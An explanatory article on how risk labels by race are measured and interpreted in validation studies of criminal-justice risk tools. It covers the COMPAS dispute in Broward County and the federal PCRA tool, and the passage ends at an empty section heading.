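# Risk labels by race in validation studies of criminal-justice risk tools

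## What a table of risk labels by race contains

A criminal-justice risk tool is a form or formula that estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date, break the conditions of release or be arrested again. Parole boards in the United States have used such tools since the 1930s, and in the 2010s the tools spread quickly to bail, sentencing and supervision (Mayson, 2019, *Bias In, Bias Out*). *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which about two thirds of the responding counties used one before trial.

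Most tools sort people into a few categories, or risk labels, such as low, moderate and high risk. A group's label share is the proportion of its members who receive a given label. Researchers who validate a tool often publish label shares by race. According to *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024), many studies have found higher average scores among people of color than among white people. Critics treat such gaps as evidence that the tools are biased. Judging whether a gap in labels is an error requires other figures, mainly on what the people in each group did afterwards.

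### From a form to a label

A tool consists of items. Some are static, meaning historical facts such as the number of prior offenses, and others are dynamic, meaning things that can change, such as the company a person keeps. Short tools for use before trial often have only static items. With an actuarial tool, the most common kind in this field, a staff member rates each item and adds up the ratings, and the total falls into a range that carries a label. (Under the alternative, structured professional judgment, a trained evaluator considers a fixed list of factors but decides personally how much each one matters.)

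A hypothetical tool gives two points for a past missed court date, two for another pending charge, one for being under 23, and one for each prior conviction, up to three. Totals of 0 to 2 are labeled low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 to 8 high. A 21-year-old with one missed court date and one conviction scores 4 and is labeled moderate. The cut points, which are the lowest scores for the moderate and high labels, are 3 and 6. If a county using the tool raised the lower cut point to 5, the same person would be labeled low risk.

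A label records which side of a cutoff a score fell on, and the score need not be a probability. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a scale from 1 to 10 that may be only loosely related to true risk. Typically fewer than 3 percent of people on pretrial release have a new arrest for a violent crime, so a person labeled "high" risk for violence relative to other defendants can still be very unlikely to commit any.

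The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, is scored the same way in every jurisdiction. A separate local framework determines the recommendation for each score, according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), and judges are free to ignore the recommendation. Two counties can therefore have identical PSA scores and quite different recommendations by race.

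A validation study compares people's risk scores with what records show they later did. Researchers at Florida State University (2021) followed the usual order when they checked the revised Virginia pretrial tool on nearly two years of data from Palm Beach County, Florida. They first described the data and tested how each item related to failure before trial, meaning a missed court date, a new arrest or a technical violation. They then measured how well the whole tool separated people who failed from people who did not, and after that they examined whether its estimates were neutral by race, ethnicity and gender.

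The choice of outcome matters as much as the statistics. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) advise against testing a pretrial tool on crimes committed after the case has closed, because the tool isn't designed to predict them. They also want researchers to use convictions, filed charges or self-reports alongside arrests, since official records may reflect police bias.

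### One table, several messages

Suppose a county scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and later checks its records for new arrests. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Label | Group A: share | Group A: new arrest | Group B: share | Group B: new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
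| Everyone | 100% | 26% | 100% | 33% |

The share columns show each group's label distribution. The "new arrest" columns give the outcome rate within each label, and the bottom row gives each group's base rate, the proportion of the whole group with the outcome.

The share columns alone can be summarized in several ways. Group B gets the high label 1.5 times as often as group A, or 10 percentage points more often. It gets the low label 0.6 times as often, or 20 points less often. If moderate and high are merged, the shares are 70 percent for B and 50 percent for A, a ratio of 1.4. When a label is rare, even a small gap can produce a large ratio. For example, shares of 4 and 2 percent differ by only two points, but one is twice the other.

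The choice of which label to compare can decide whether a tool passes a test. American employment regulators use a four-fifths rule, quoted by Mayson, under which they generally regard a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not govern risk tools, but it can be applied to the invented county. If "selection" means getting the low label, B's rate is 60 percent of A's and the tool fails. If it means avoiding the high label, B's rate is 70 percent and A's is 80 percent, so B's rate is 87.5 percent of A's and the tool passes.

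The percentages also depend on who is counted. Many local studies of pretrial tools cover only released people, because defendants jailed until trial cannot miss a court date. Suppose judges in the invented county release 90 percent of people with the low label, 75 percent with the moderate label and 40 percent with the high label, whatever their group. That leaves 755 people from group A and 690 from group B. Among them, 10.6 percent of A and 17.4 percent of B have the high label. The gap has narrowed from 10 points to about 7, but the ratio has grown from 1.5 to 1.64, so a writer could present the disparity among released people as either smaller or larger.

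A researcher might also divide the number of high labels in each group by the group's whole population in the county. If police arrest three times as large a proportion of B's residents as of A's, then B's residents are 4.5 times as likely as A's to get a high label, although the tool itself contributes only the factor of 1.5. Mayson adds the option of comparing only defendants with equivalent criminal histories and other legitimate predictors, which scholars call conditional statistical parity. Each restriction hides some of the difference, and the researcher needs to justify leaving it out.

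Selection by the police can also have the opposite effect. Lawson and colleagues reason that because Black people are more likely than white people to come into contact with the police and be arrested, the arrested Black population probably contains a larger proportion of low-risk people. The gap in average scores should then vary between settings, even for a well-validated tool.

### Three questions that people run together

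Desmarais and colleagues write in their review of pretrial tools that discussion of racial bias in risk tools often conflates several questions. One is whether Black and Brown people receive higher scores or labels than white people. Another is whether they have higher rates of criminal behavior, either in fact or because of unfair policing. A third is whether the tool over-classifies them at the higher levels and under-classifies them at the lower ones, relative to their actual rates. Desmarais and colleagues consider only over-classification relevant to a tool's predictive validity.

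In the invented county, the share columns show that B gets higher labels than A, and the bottom row shows that B has a higher base rate (33 percent against 26). To look for over-classification, a reader has to compare outcome rates at the same label. Those rates match, with 60 percent of people with the high label having a new arrest in each group, so the higher labels do not exaggerate B's arrest rate.

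Desmarais and Zottola (2020), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, say that people with higher true rates of violent reoffending should receive higher scores. Lawson and colleagues likewise say that an average difference in scores is not necessarily a sign of bias, since an unbiased tool will produce one if a group is truly more likely to reoffend "or more likely to be apprehended". A group can, however, be apprehended more often without reoffending more. Desmarais and colleagues define over-classification relative to actual criminal behavior, but a validation study usually has only arrests or missed court dates. A tool can match both groups' arrest records perfectly even if those records overstate one group's offending, so a finding of no bias shows only that the labels fit the recorded outcome.

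A difference between groups in label shares, whatever its cause, is called differential impact. Legal writers speak of disparate impact, but Lawson and colleagues use that term to mean that a tool leads to harsher legal outcomes for one group than the group would have had without it. Measuring this requires a comparison with decisions made without the tool, and no table of labels contains those decisions. In their review of 21 articles on 13 instruments, ten articles found that adopting a tool did not create or worsen disparities, eight found that it reduced them, and three found disparate impact. Lawson and colleagues rated the quality of the research as low overall.

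### How shares, rates and base rates fit together

The three kinds of figure in the table are tied by arithmetic. Take a group of N people. Let n be the number who get a particular label, and y the number of those who go on to have the outcome. Everyone has exactly one label, so adding up the y's over all the labels gives everyone in the group with the outcome, and dividing that sum by N gives the base rate. Each term y/N is the same as (n/N) × (y/n). The first factor is the label share and the second is the outcome rate within the label. Hence:

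base rate = sum over all labels of (label share × outcome rate within the label)

For group A this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 60, or 5 + 9 + 12 = 26 percent. For group B it is 3 + 12 + 18 = 33 percent. The identity holds for any tool and any outcome, as long as all the figures cover the same people. The figures will not add up if a report takes its shares from everyone assessed but its outcome rates only from people who were released.

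A group's base rate is the sum, over all labels, of the share of the group given each label times the outcome rate within that label. Two groups with the same shares and the same outcome rates within labels therefore have the same base rate. If their base rates differ, the groups must differ in their label shares, in their outcome rates within labels, or in both, whatever items and cut points the tool uses.

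Statistical parity requires each label to be equally common in every group. Calibration requires people with the same score or label to have the same outcome rate, whatever their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that when scores are calibrated probabilities, groups with different base rates must have different average scores. If 30 percent of the people in a group who score 0.3 have the outcome, and the same holds for every other score, then the group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate.

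Checking statistical parity requires no outcome data, as Bargh (2026) points out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, so a county can do it the day after it adopts a tool. Bargh, who works at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, says that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the criterion for this reason, and urges their users to examine base rates before relying on it. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) explain in *Fairness Metrics* that when base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity, because it correctly picks out a larger share of one group.

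Garg and colleagues show that two groups with different base rates can have equal shares in one label and equal outcome rates within that label, which matters for tables that report only the top label. Suppose the base rates of new arrest are 26 and 33 percent, and that in each group 20 percent of people get the high label and 60 percent of those have a new arrest. Among people below "high," 17.5 percent then have a new arrest in the first group and about 26 percent in the second. The high label includes 46 percent of the people who are later arrested in the first group and 36 percent in the second. If the outcome rates below the high label also have to match, the combination is in general impossible.

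### When the same label means different things

The second invented county has equal shares and something else wrong.

| Label | Share in both groups | Group C: new arrest | Group D: new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 26% | 25.5% |

The tool assigns each label to the same share of both groups, so it satisfies statistical parity exactly, and the groups' base rates are almost the same. But people labeled "high" have a 60 percent chance of a new arrest in group C and a 45 percent chance in group D, so a judge who detains everyone with that label is detaining people from D on weaker grounds. The low label makes people from D look safer than they are. If D's rate at the high label were 47.5 percent, its base rate would be exactly 26 percent, the same as C's, so even equal shares and equal base rates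 would not have revealed the problem.

This is predictive bias, also called differential prediction: a difference between groups in the outcome rate at the same score. The standard test, which Lawson and colleagues call the Cleary method, is a regression that predicts the outcome from the score, then adds race, then adds the product of race and score. If adding race improves the prediction, one group has a higher outcome rate at the same score. If adding the product improves it, the outcome rate rises more steeply with the score in one group. Here, the rate rises by 50 points from low to high in C and by 30 in D.

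Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Computed from the three labels, with ties counting as half, it is 0.75 for group C and 0.66 for group D. The problem is visible in the AUC here, but the AUC measures only ranking within a group. Adding two points to the score of everyone in D would not change D's AUC, although each score would then overstate risk compared with the same score in C. Equal AUCs are therefore weak evidence that a label means the same thing for both groups.

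The false positive rate is the proportion of people without the outcome who were labelled higher risk, and the false negative rate is the proportion of people with the outcome who were labelled lower risk. In the first county, with "high" as the positive label, the false positive rate is 80 out of 740 people in group A, or 11 percent, and 120 out of 670 in group B, or 18 percent. The false negative rates are 54 and 45 percent. Yet the positive predictive value, the proportion of people labelled higher risk who have the outcome, is 60 percent in both groups. This conflict between equal predictive values and unequal error rates set off the dispute over the COMPAS tool in Broward County, Florida. If moderate also counts as a positive label, the false positive rates become 39 and 60 percent, so error rates, like label shares, depend on the cut point. Mayson notes an objection to the vocabulary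 of error, which is that a tool that gives a person a 60 percent chance of arrest has not made a false statement if no arrest follows.

Of these measures, calibration has kept the strongest claim to being a requirement of fairness. Calibrated scores are usually said to "mean the same thing" in every group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes this and argues that calibration has no such special moral standing. One reason for caution is that calibration by race compares averages for whole racial groups, each of which mixes young and old, men and women. A high label could have a 60 percent arrest rate in two racial groups, but in one group the rate could be 80 percent for the young and 40 percent for the old, while in the other it is 60 percent for everybody.

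Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a tool can pass a calibration test and still discriminate. In their example, redlining, a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants could score people by neighborhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default at similar rates within each neighborhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still denies loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas.

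Something similar could happen in the first county. Suppose a group E has the same 26 percent base rate as A and the same rates of 10, 30 and 60 percent within the three labels, but its label shares are 35, 55 and 10 percent. The identity holds (3.5 + 16.5 + 6 = 26) and the tool is calibrated. Group E has half as many high labels as A, which looks lenient, but it also has far fewer low ones. If this is because the county's records on E are too thin for the tool to tell its members apart as well, then some people in E are missing a low label they would have received with fuller records.

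## COMPAS in Broward County, Florida

The most disputed figures on risk labels by race come from Broward County, around Fort Lauderdale. Staff there scored people after arrest with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe, now called equivant. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation published that May, reported that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool was equally accurate for both groups. Two months later, in the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS at sentencing, with warnings attached. Researchers have been reanalyzing the Broward records since the ProPublica story was published.

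### How ProPublica built the data

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS for pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. They dropped everyone scored at parole, probation or another stage, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. Each had scores from 1 to 10 for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 were labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters analyzed only the recidivism and violence scores.

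The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them measure a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

To measure recidivism, the reporters searched the county clerk's website for criminal records up to April 1, 2016, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters defined recidivism as a new criminal offense within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They used the race recorded by the sheriff's office.

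The two-year window came from Northpointe's guide to the recidivism score. It fits bail decisions less well, since many cases close long before two years are up. Other researchers also objected that Northpointe may have intended the score mainly for people already in prison. ProPublica therefore tested the score as Northpointe defined it, but on people for whom the county was using it to make a narrower decision about bail.

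### The spread of scores

ProPublica first plotted the recidivism scores of 6,172 people, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. Black defendants were spread roughly evenly over the ten scores. White defendants were concentrated at the low end, with fewer at each higher score.

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) gives counts by label for a larger set of 8,690 people from the same records. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

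| Label (scores) | Black defendants (5,133) | White defendants (3,557) | Norm group, by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 42.5% | 66.4% | 40% |
| Medium (5–7) | 30.0% | 22.5% | 30% |
| High (8–10) | 27.6% | 11.1% | 30% |

The last column follows from how Northpointe makes the scores. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) explain in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that the company ranks each raw score against a norm group, so that every score from 1 to 10 covers an equal share of that group. A high label therefore means "in the top 30 percent of the norm group" and does not correspond to a fixed probability of arrest. In Broward, Black defendants' scores were distributed almost exactly like the norm group's, while white defendants' scores were well below them.

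Black defendants received the high label 2.5 times as often as white defendants. ProPublica usually combined the medium and high labels into one "higher risk" category because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores. In the file of 7,214 people that ProPublica used to count errors, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants were in that category.

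Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, measured the difference between the two groups' score distributions. The averages differ by 0.60 standard deviations, and 24.5 percent of one group would have to move to other scores for the histograms to match. The largest gap between the groups that any division of the ten scores into two categories could produce is also 24.5 percentage points. ProPublica's merged category, which divides the scores between 4 and 5, comes close to that maximum with a gap of 24.0 points.

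### Two ways of counting the same mistakes

Angwin and colleagues opened their story with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter from the street, and COMPAS rated Borden high risk, with a score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, shoplifted $86 worth of tools and was rated low risk, with a score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

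Two cases can't establish a pattern, but ProPublica also counted everybody in the same positions as Borden and Prater.

| Label and outcome within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low risk, new arrest (like Prater) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (like Borden) | 805 | 349 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
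| Everyone | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica calculated error rates separately for defendants with and without a new arrest. Among those with no new arrest, 45 percent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a higher-risk label (the false positive rate). Among those with a new arrest, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low-risk label (the false negative rate). Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants.

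Northpointe researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied by dividing the same errors by the number of people given each label. Among people labeled higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41 percent of white defendants (349 of 854) did not reoffend. Among people labeled low risk, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended. These differences are smaller than the ones ProPublica reported and both run in the opposite direction, if anything favoring Black defendants. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups. The labels matched the outcome for 64 percent of Black and 67 percent of white defendants.

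ProPublica had also calculated the false positive rates with only the high label counted as a prediction of crime, as some critics thought it should have done instead of using a lower cut point. The rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The gap narrowed in percentage points, but the ratio rose to about three. For the violence score, with medium and high merged, the false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. Only 21 percent of Black and 17 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk label for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime.

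### Chouldechova's relation

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied to each other through the base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of people with the outcome is pN. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool labels a fraction 1 − FNR of them higher risk, so there are pN(1 − FNR) correct higher-risk labels. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect higher-risk labels for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of people labeled higher risk who do not have the outcome. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by everyone without the outcome, which is (1 − p)N people. N cancels, and the result is:

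FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The relation holds for any tool, outcome and group, because it only rearranges four counts. These are the Broward figures:

| Quantity | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% | |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| FPR (product of the three rows above) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

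Northpointe's figures are in the PPV row, where the groups are close and the small difference favors Black defendants. ProPublica's are in the last two rows. The difference in base rates contributes most to the gap in false positive rates. Both sides' numbers are correct, and given the PPVs and these base rates, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

If a higher-risk label had meant the same for both groups, with 59.1 percent of the people who got one having a new arrest, the error rates would have had to differ. To bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one, COMPAS would have had to give the low-risk label to about 68 percent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, instead of 28 percent. If the label had kept that meaning and both groups had the white false negative rate of 48 percent, the false positive rates would still have been 38 percent for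 Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Giving both groups the same error rates would have made the label's meaning differ by race. With the white error rates applied to everyone, 70 percent of Black defendants labeled higher risk would have had a new arrest, compared with 59 percent of white defendants. Chouldechova thinks equal error rates may be preferable in some cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores that are probabilities, without using a cut point. They set three conditions: the scores must be calibrated within each group, people without the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with the outcome. The last two conditions generalize ProPublica's complaint.

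The proof uses the fact that in a calibrated group of N people, k of whom have the outcome, the scores add up to k. Let x be the average score of the people without the outcome and y the average score of those with it. Then (N − k)x + ky = k, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = k/(N − k). The right-hand side equals p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and is 1.06 for Black and 0.65 for white defendants in ProPublica's file. If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is a tool that gives a score of 0 to everyone without the outcome and 1 to everyone with it, because the left-hand side is then 0/0, which is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results don't depend on how the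 scores are produced, so they also apply to a judge who estimates probabilities by instinct.

### What follows from the impossibility

A gap in false positive rates can do harm even though it isn't proof that Northpointe built COMPAS badly. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule under which a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to the penalty. If that amount is 12 months, the Broward error rates mean that Black defendants who do not reoffend get 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. Among defendants who do reoffend, Black defendants get 2.4 months more on average.

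Longer criminal records account for only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, gender, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

ProPublica's widely quoted finding that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score comes from a similar regression, which also controls for whether the person reoffended. In this model, a white man between 25 and 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no new arrest has an 18 percent chance of a higher-risk label. An otherwise identical Black man has a 26 percent chance, which is 1.45 times as high. The ratio is smaller for people who start with a greater chance of a higher-risk label.

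Both regressions compare the labels given to people with the same outcome. The usual test for predictive bias instead compares outcomes among people with the same label. ProPublica ran that test too, using a model that allows for time, and found that Black defendants reoffended at about 1.3 times the rate of white defendants at the low label and about 1.1 times at medium and high. COMPAS fails this test more plainly by gender, since 61 percent of men with the high label reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women.

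### What the histograms can settle

The histograms show that COMPAS labeled Black and white defendants very differently. They are not enough on their own to settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, and ProPublica wrote that the distributions do not account for other demographic and behavioral factors.

Among white defendants, 29 percent of those labeled low risk and 59 percent of those labeled higher risk had a new arrest. Overall, 51 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest. If the two merged labels had meant the same thing for Black defendants as for white defendants, about 75 percent of Black defendants would have needed the higher-risk label, but only 59 percent received it. (The 75 percent figure is rough because it squeezes ten scores into two categories.) Someone who takes the arrest records at face value could therefore conclude that the racial gap in the histograms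 was too small, while someone who believes that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct could conclude that it was too large.

Chiappa and Isaac argue that if uneven policing helped produce the base rates, the two sides were arguing over the wrong criteria. A tool that predicted every arrest perfectly would have equal error rates and equal predictive values in both groups, but it would still reproduce any unfairness in the arrests. They say it then hardly matters that the two criteria conflict when prediction is imperfect.

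### An error in the two-year file

According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the regression on two-year outcomes included only people with two years of records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file also included people without two years of records. The records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This left 998 extra people in the file, all counted as reoffenders.

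Removing them cuts the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. By race, the figures change as follows:

| Measure | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Labeled higher risk, no new arrest | 37% | 45% | 41% | 51% |
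| Labeled low risk, new arrest | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

Correcting the mistake doesn't change the false positive rates, which depend only on people without a new arrest, because the mistake didn't affect that group. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others. ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's comparison between the groups also holds, but the corrected results are worse for the tool, with about half of all higher-risk labels going to people who had no new arrest. Northpointe had used the same file in its reply without noticing the problem. The correction also slightly increases the conflict between the two criteria, since the ratio of p/(1 − p) between the groups rises from 1.63 to about 1.73.

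The original file is still in use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the 2016 error rates for 7,214 defendants and concludes that both sides were right. That conclusion still holds after the correction, but anyone calculating base rates or predictive values needs the corrected file.

### Later reanalyses

Most later work on Broward uses the same 2013 and 2014 scores, so it tests COMPAS as it worked then, not the version a court may be using now. For example, *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compares Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants in ProPublica's dataset and reports evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics. In ProPublica's own regression, however, Hispanic defendants were less likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a higher-risk label.

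Instead of using the two-year file, Han and colleagues followed each person from first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for some other reason or the end of the records, and used methods designed for follow-up periods of different lengths. Among people with the medium or high label, they found no significant difference between Black and white defendants in how soon or how often they were arrested again. Among people with the low label, Black defendants were arrested again sooner and more often. The gap reached 6.5 percentage points and persisted among people with identical scores from 1 to 10. It became statistically detectable only after about nine months, so researchers who followed people for six months could easily have reported that the low label meant the same thing for both groups.

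This agrees with ProPublica's 2016 finding that the difference was largest at the low label. The difference is predictive bias by the usual test, and it means that a low label understated the chance of a new arrest for Black defendants relative to white ones. Han and colleagues read it as a sign that something outside the score affects what happens after release, perhaps unequal access to housing, jobs and support. They also allow that policing after release may differ by race. The Broward records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The low label was too lenient if Black defendants who received it were committing more offenses than white defendants with the same label, but it may have been accurate if police were only watching them more closely.

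Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the argument from base rates. They point out that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, and say they know of no evidence that Black people offend at a significantly higher rate. On this view, the 51 and 39 percent in Chouldechova's relation measure arrests and can't justify the gap in error rates. They apply causal methods to the Broward data and conclude that race itself raises risk scores and that prediction models worsen the bias already in the data.

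Their objection to treating arrests as crimes is sound, and Northpointe's figures do not resolve it. The arithmetic holds for any outcome, but the objection limits the conclusions that the arithmetic can support. The claim that the models make bias worse is harder to establish for COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the Broward file the tool's training dataset, but ProPublica assembled it from people whom COMPAS had already scored, and Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to develop the score are not public. A model fitted to the Broward records could amplify bias in a way that Northpointe's own formula does not, or the reverse.

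## The federal probation risk tool (PCRA)

The Broward records come from one county, where staff used COMPAS for bail decisions. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, ran a much larger test for predictive bias on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Federal probation officers complete the PCRA when a convicted person starts probation or supervised release, the period of supervision that follows a federal prison term. Black people scored higher on average than white people, but Black and white people with the same score were arrested at nearly the same rate.

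Jennifer Skeem is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Christopher Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which built the PCRA, and co-wrote the papers on the tool's construction.

### The tool, the people and the outcome

The PCRA has 15 items worth up to 18 points. Most items add one point if they apply, such as being unemployed or having a recent drug problem. Prior arrests add up to three points, and age adds up to two, with anyone under 26 getting the full two. The total determines whether a person is labeled low, low/moderate, moderate or high risk. Officers use the label to decide how closely to supervise someone, and the items that can change, such as unemployment, to decide which services to offer.

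Skeem and Lowenkamp started with 150,614 people whom officers had assessed between August 2010 and November 2013. They dropped 83,894 because less than a year had passed since the assessment, and 1,007 because their assessments had missing items. They also dropped 17,238 people who were neither Black nor non-Hispanic white, so the study has no results for Hispanic, Asian or Native American people. These exclusions left 48,475 people.

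The Black people in this group were younger than the white people, more often male, and convicted of different offenses. To separate race from these differences, Skeem and Lowenkamp paired each Black person at random with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offense. The result was a matched sample of 33,074, half Black and half white. The typical member was a 39-year-old man convicted of a drug offense. (The abstract gives the sample as 34,794. That number was already in the November 2015 abstract reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Risk, Race & Recidivism* (2015), so it is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

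Skeem and Lowenkamp used national arrest records to count new arrests of any kind, excluding technical violations of supervision. They separately counted arrests for homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery or assault, and relied mainly on these violent arrests because police have less discretion over them than over drug or public-order arrests. They followed everyone for at least a year, and for almost three years on average. In that time, 31 percent of the Black people and 24 percent of the white people had a new arrest. For violent arrests, the figures were 9 and 6 percent.

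### The regression test, step by step

To check for predictive bias, Skeem and Lowenkamp used the Cleary method with logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. Let p be a person's chance of a new arrest. The odds of arrest are p/(1 − p), so a 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25. Let W be 1 for a white person and 0 for a Black person. The full model is:

log odds of arrest = a + b × score + c × W + d × (W × score)

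The number b is the increase in the log odds with each extra point. The number c shifts one group's line up or down (a difference in intercepts), and d makes it steeper or flatter (a difference in slopes). If there is no predictive bias, c and d are both zero and a single line fits everybody.

Skeem and Lowenkamp fitted four models. Model 1 included only race, Model 2 only the score, Model 3 both, and Model 4 both plus their product. Comparing Models 2 and 3 tests whether the intercept differs by race, and comparing Models 3 and 4 tests whether the slope does. The table reports odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 0.72 means that white people's odds of arrest were 28 percent lower than Black people's.

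| Odds ratio | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| White compared with Black, ignoring the score (Model 1) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| White compared with Black, at the same score (Model 3) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Change in that ratio with each extra point (Model 4) | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The odds of any arrest were 1.30 times as high with each additional PCRA point. Most of the racial difference in arrests disappeared once the model included the score. The remaining difference, an odds ratio of 0.92 for white people compared with Black people, is small in practice. At a score where 30 percent of Black people have a new arrest, about 28 percent of white people do. The difference for violent arrests was larger and statistically significant.

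With samples this big, even trivial differences can pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so Skeem and Lowenkamp set a much stricter one (p < .001) and paid more attention to the size of the effects. This is reasonable, but the "no significant difference" in the slopes for any arrest was a near miss. The test statistic was 10.64, and the strict threshold requires about 10.83. Read at face value, Model 4 implies that white people were arrested less often than Black people at low scores and about as often, or slightly more often, at high ones. The arrest rates within each label have the same pattern:

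| Label | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: white | Violent arrest: Black | Violent arrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |
| Everyone | 31% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

None of these gaps is more than four percentage points, so a probation officer who read each label the same way for both groups would rarely make a large error. The AUC for violent arrests was also similar, at 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for white people.

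Without the matching, among all 48,475 people, white people's odds of arrest at the same score were 19 percent lower than Black people's for any offense and 26 percent lower for violence. Both differences were significant. These figures describe the tool in use, because officers supervise the unmatched population. The differences may be partly because the PCRA has no item for sex and a larger share of the Black group was male. The score understated Black people's chance of a recorded arrest relative to white people's, so any bias is in the same direction as the one Han and colleagues found at the low label in Broward.

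### How large the score gap was

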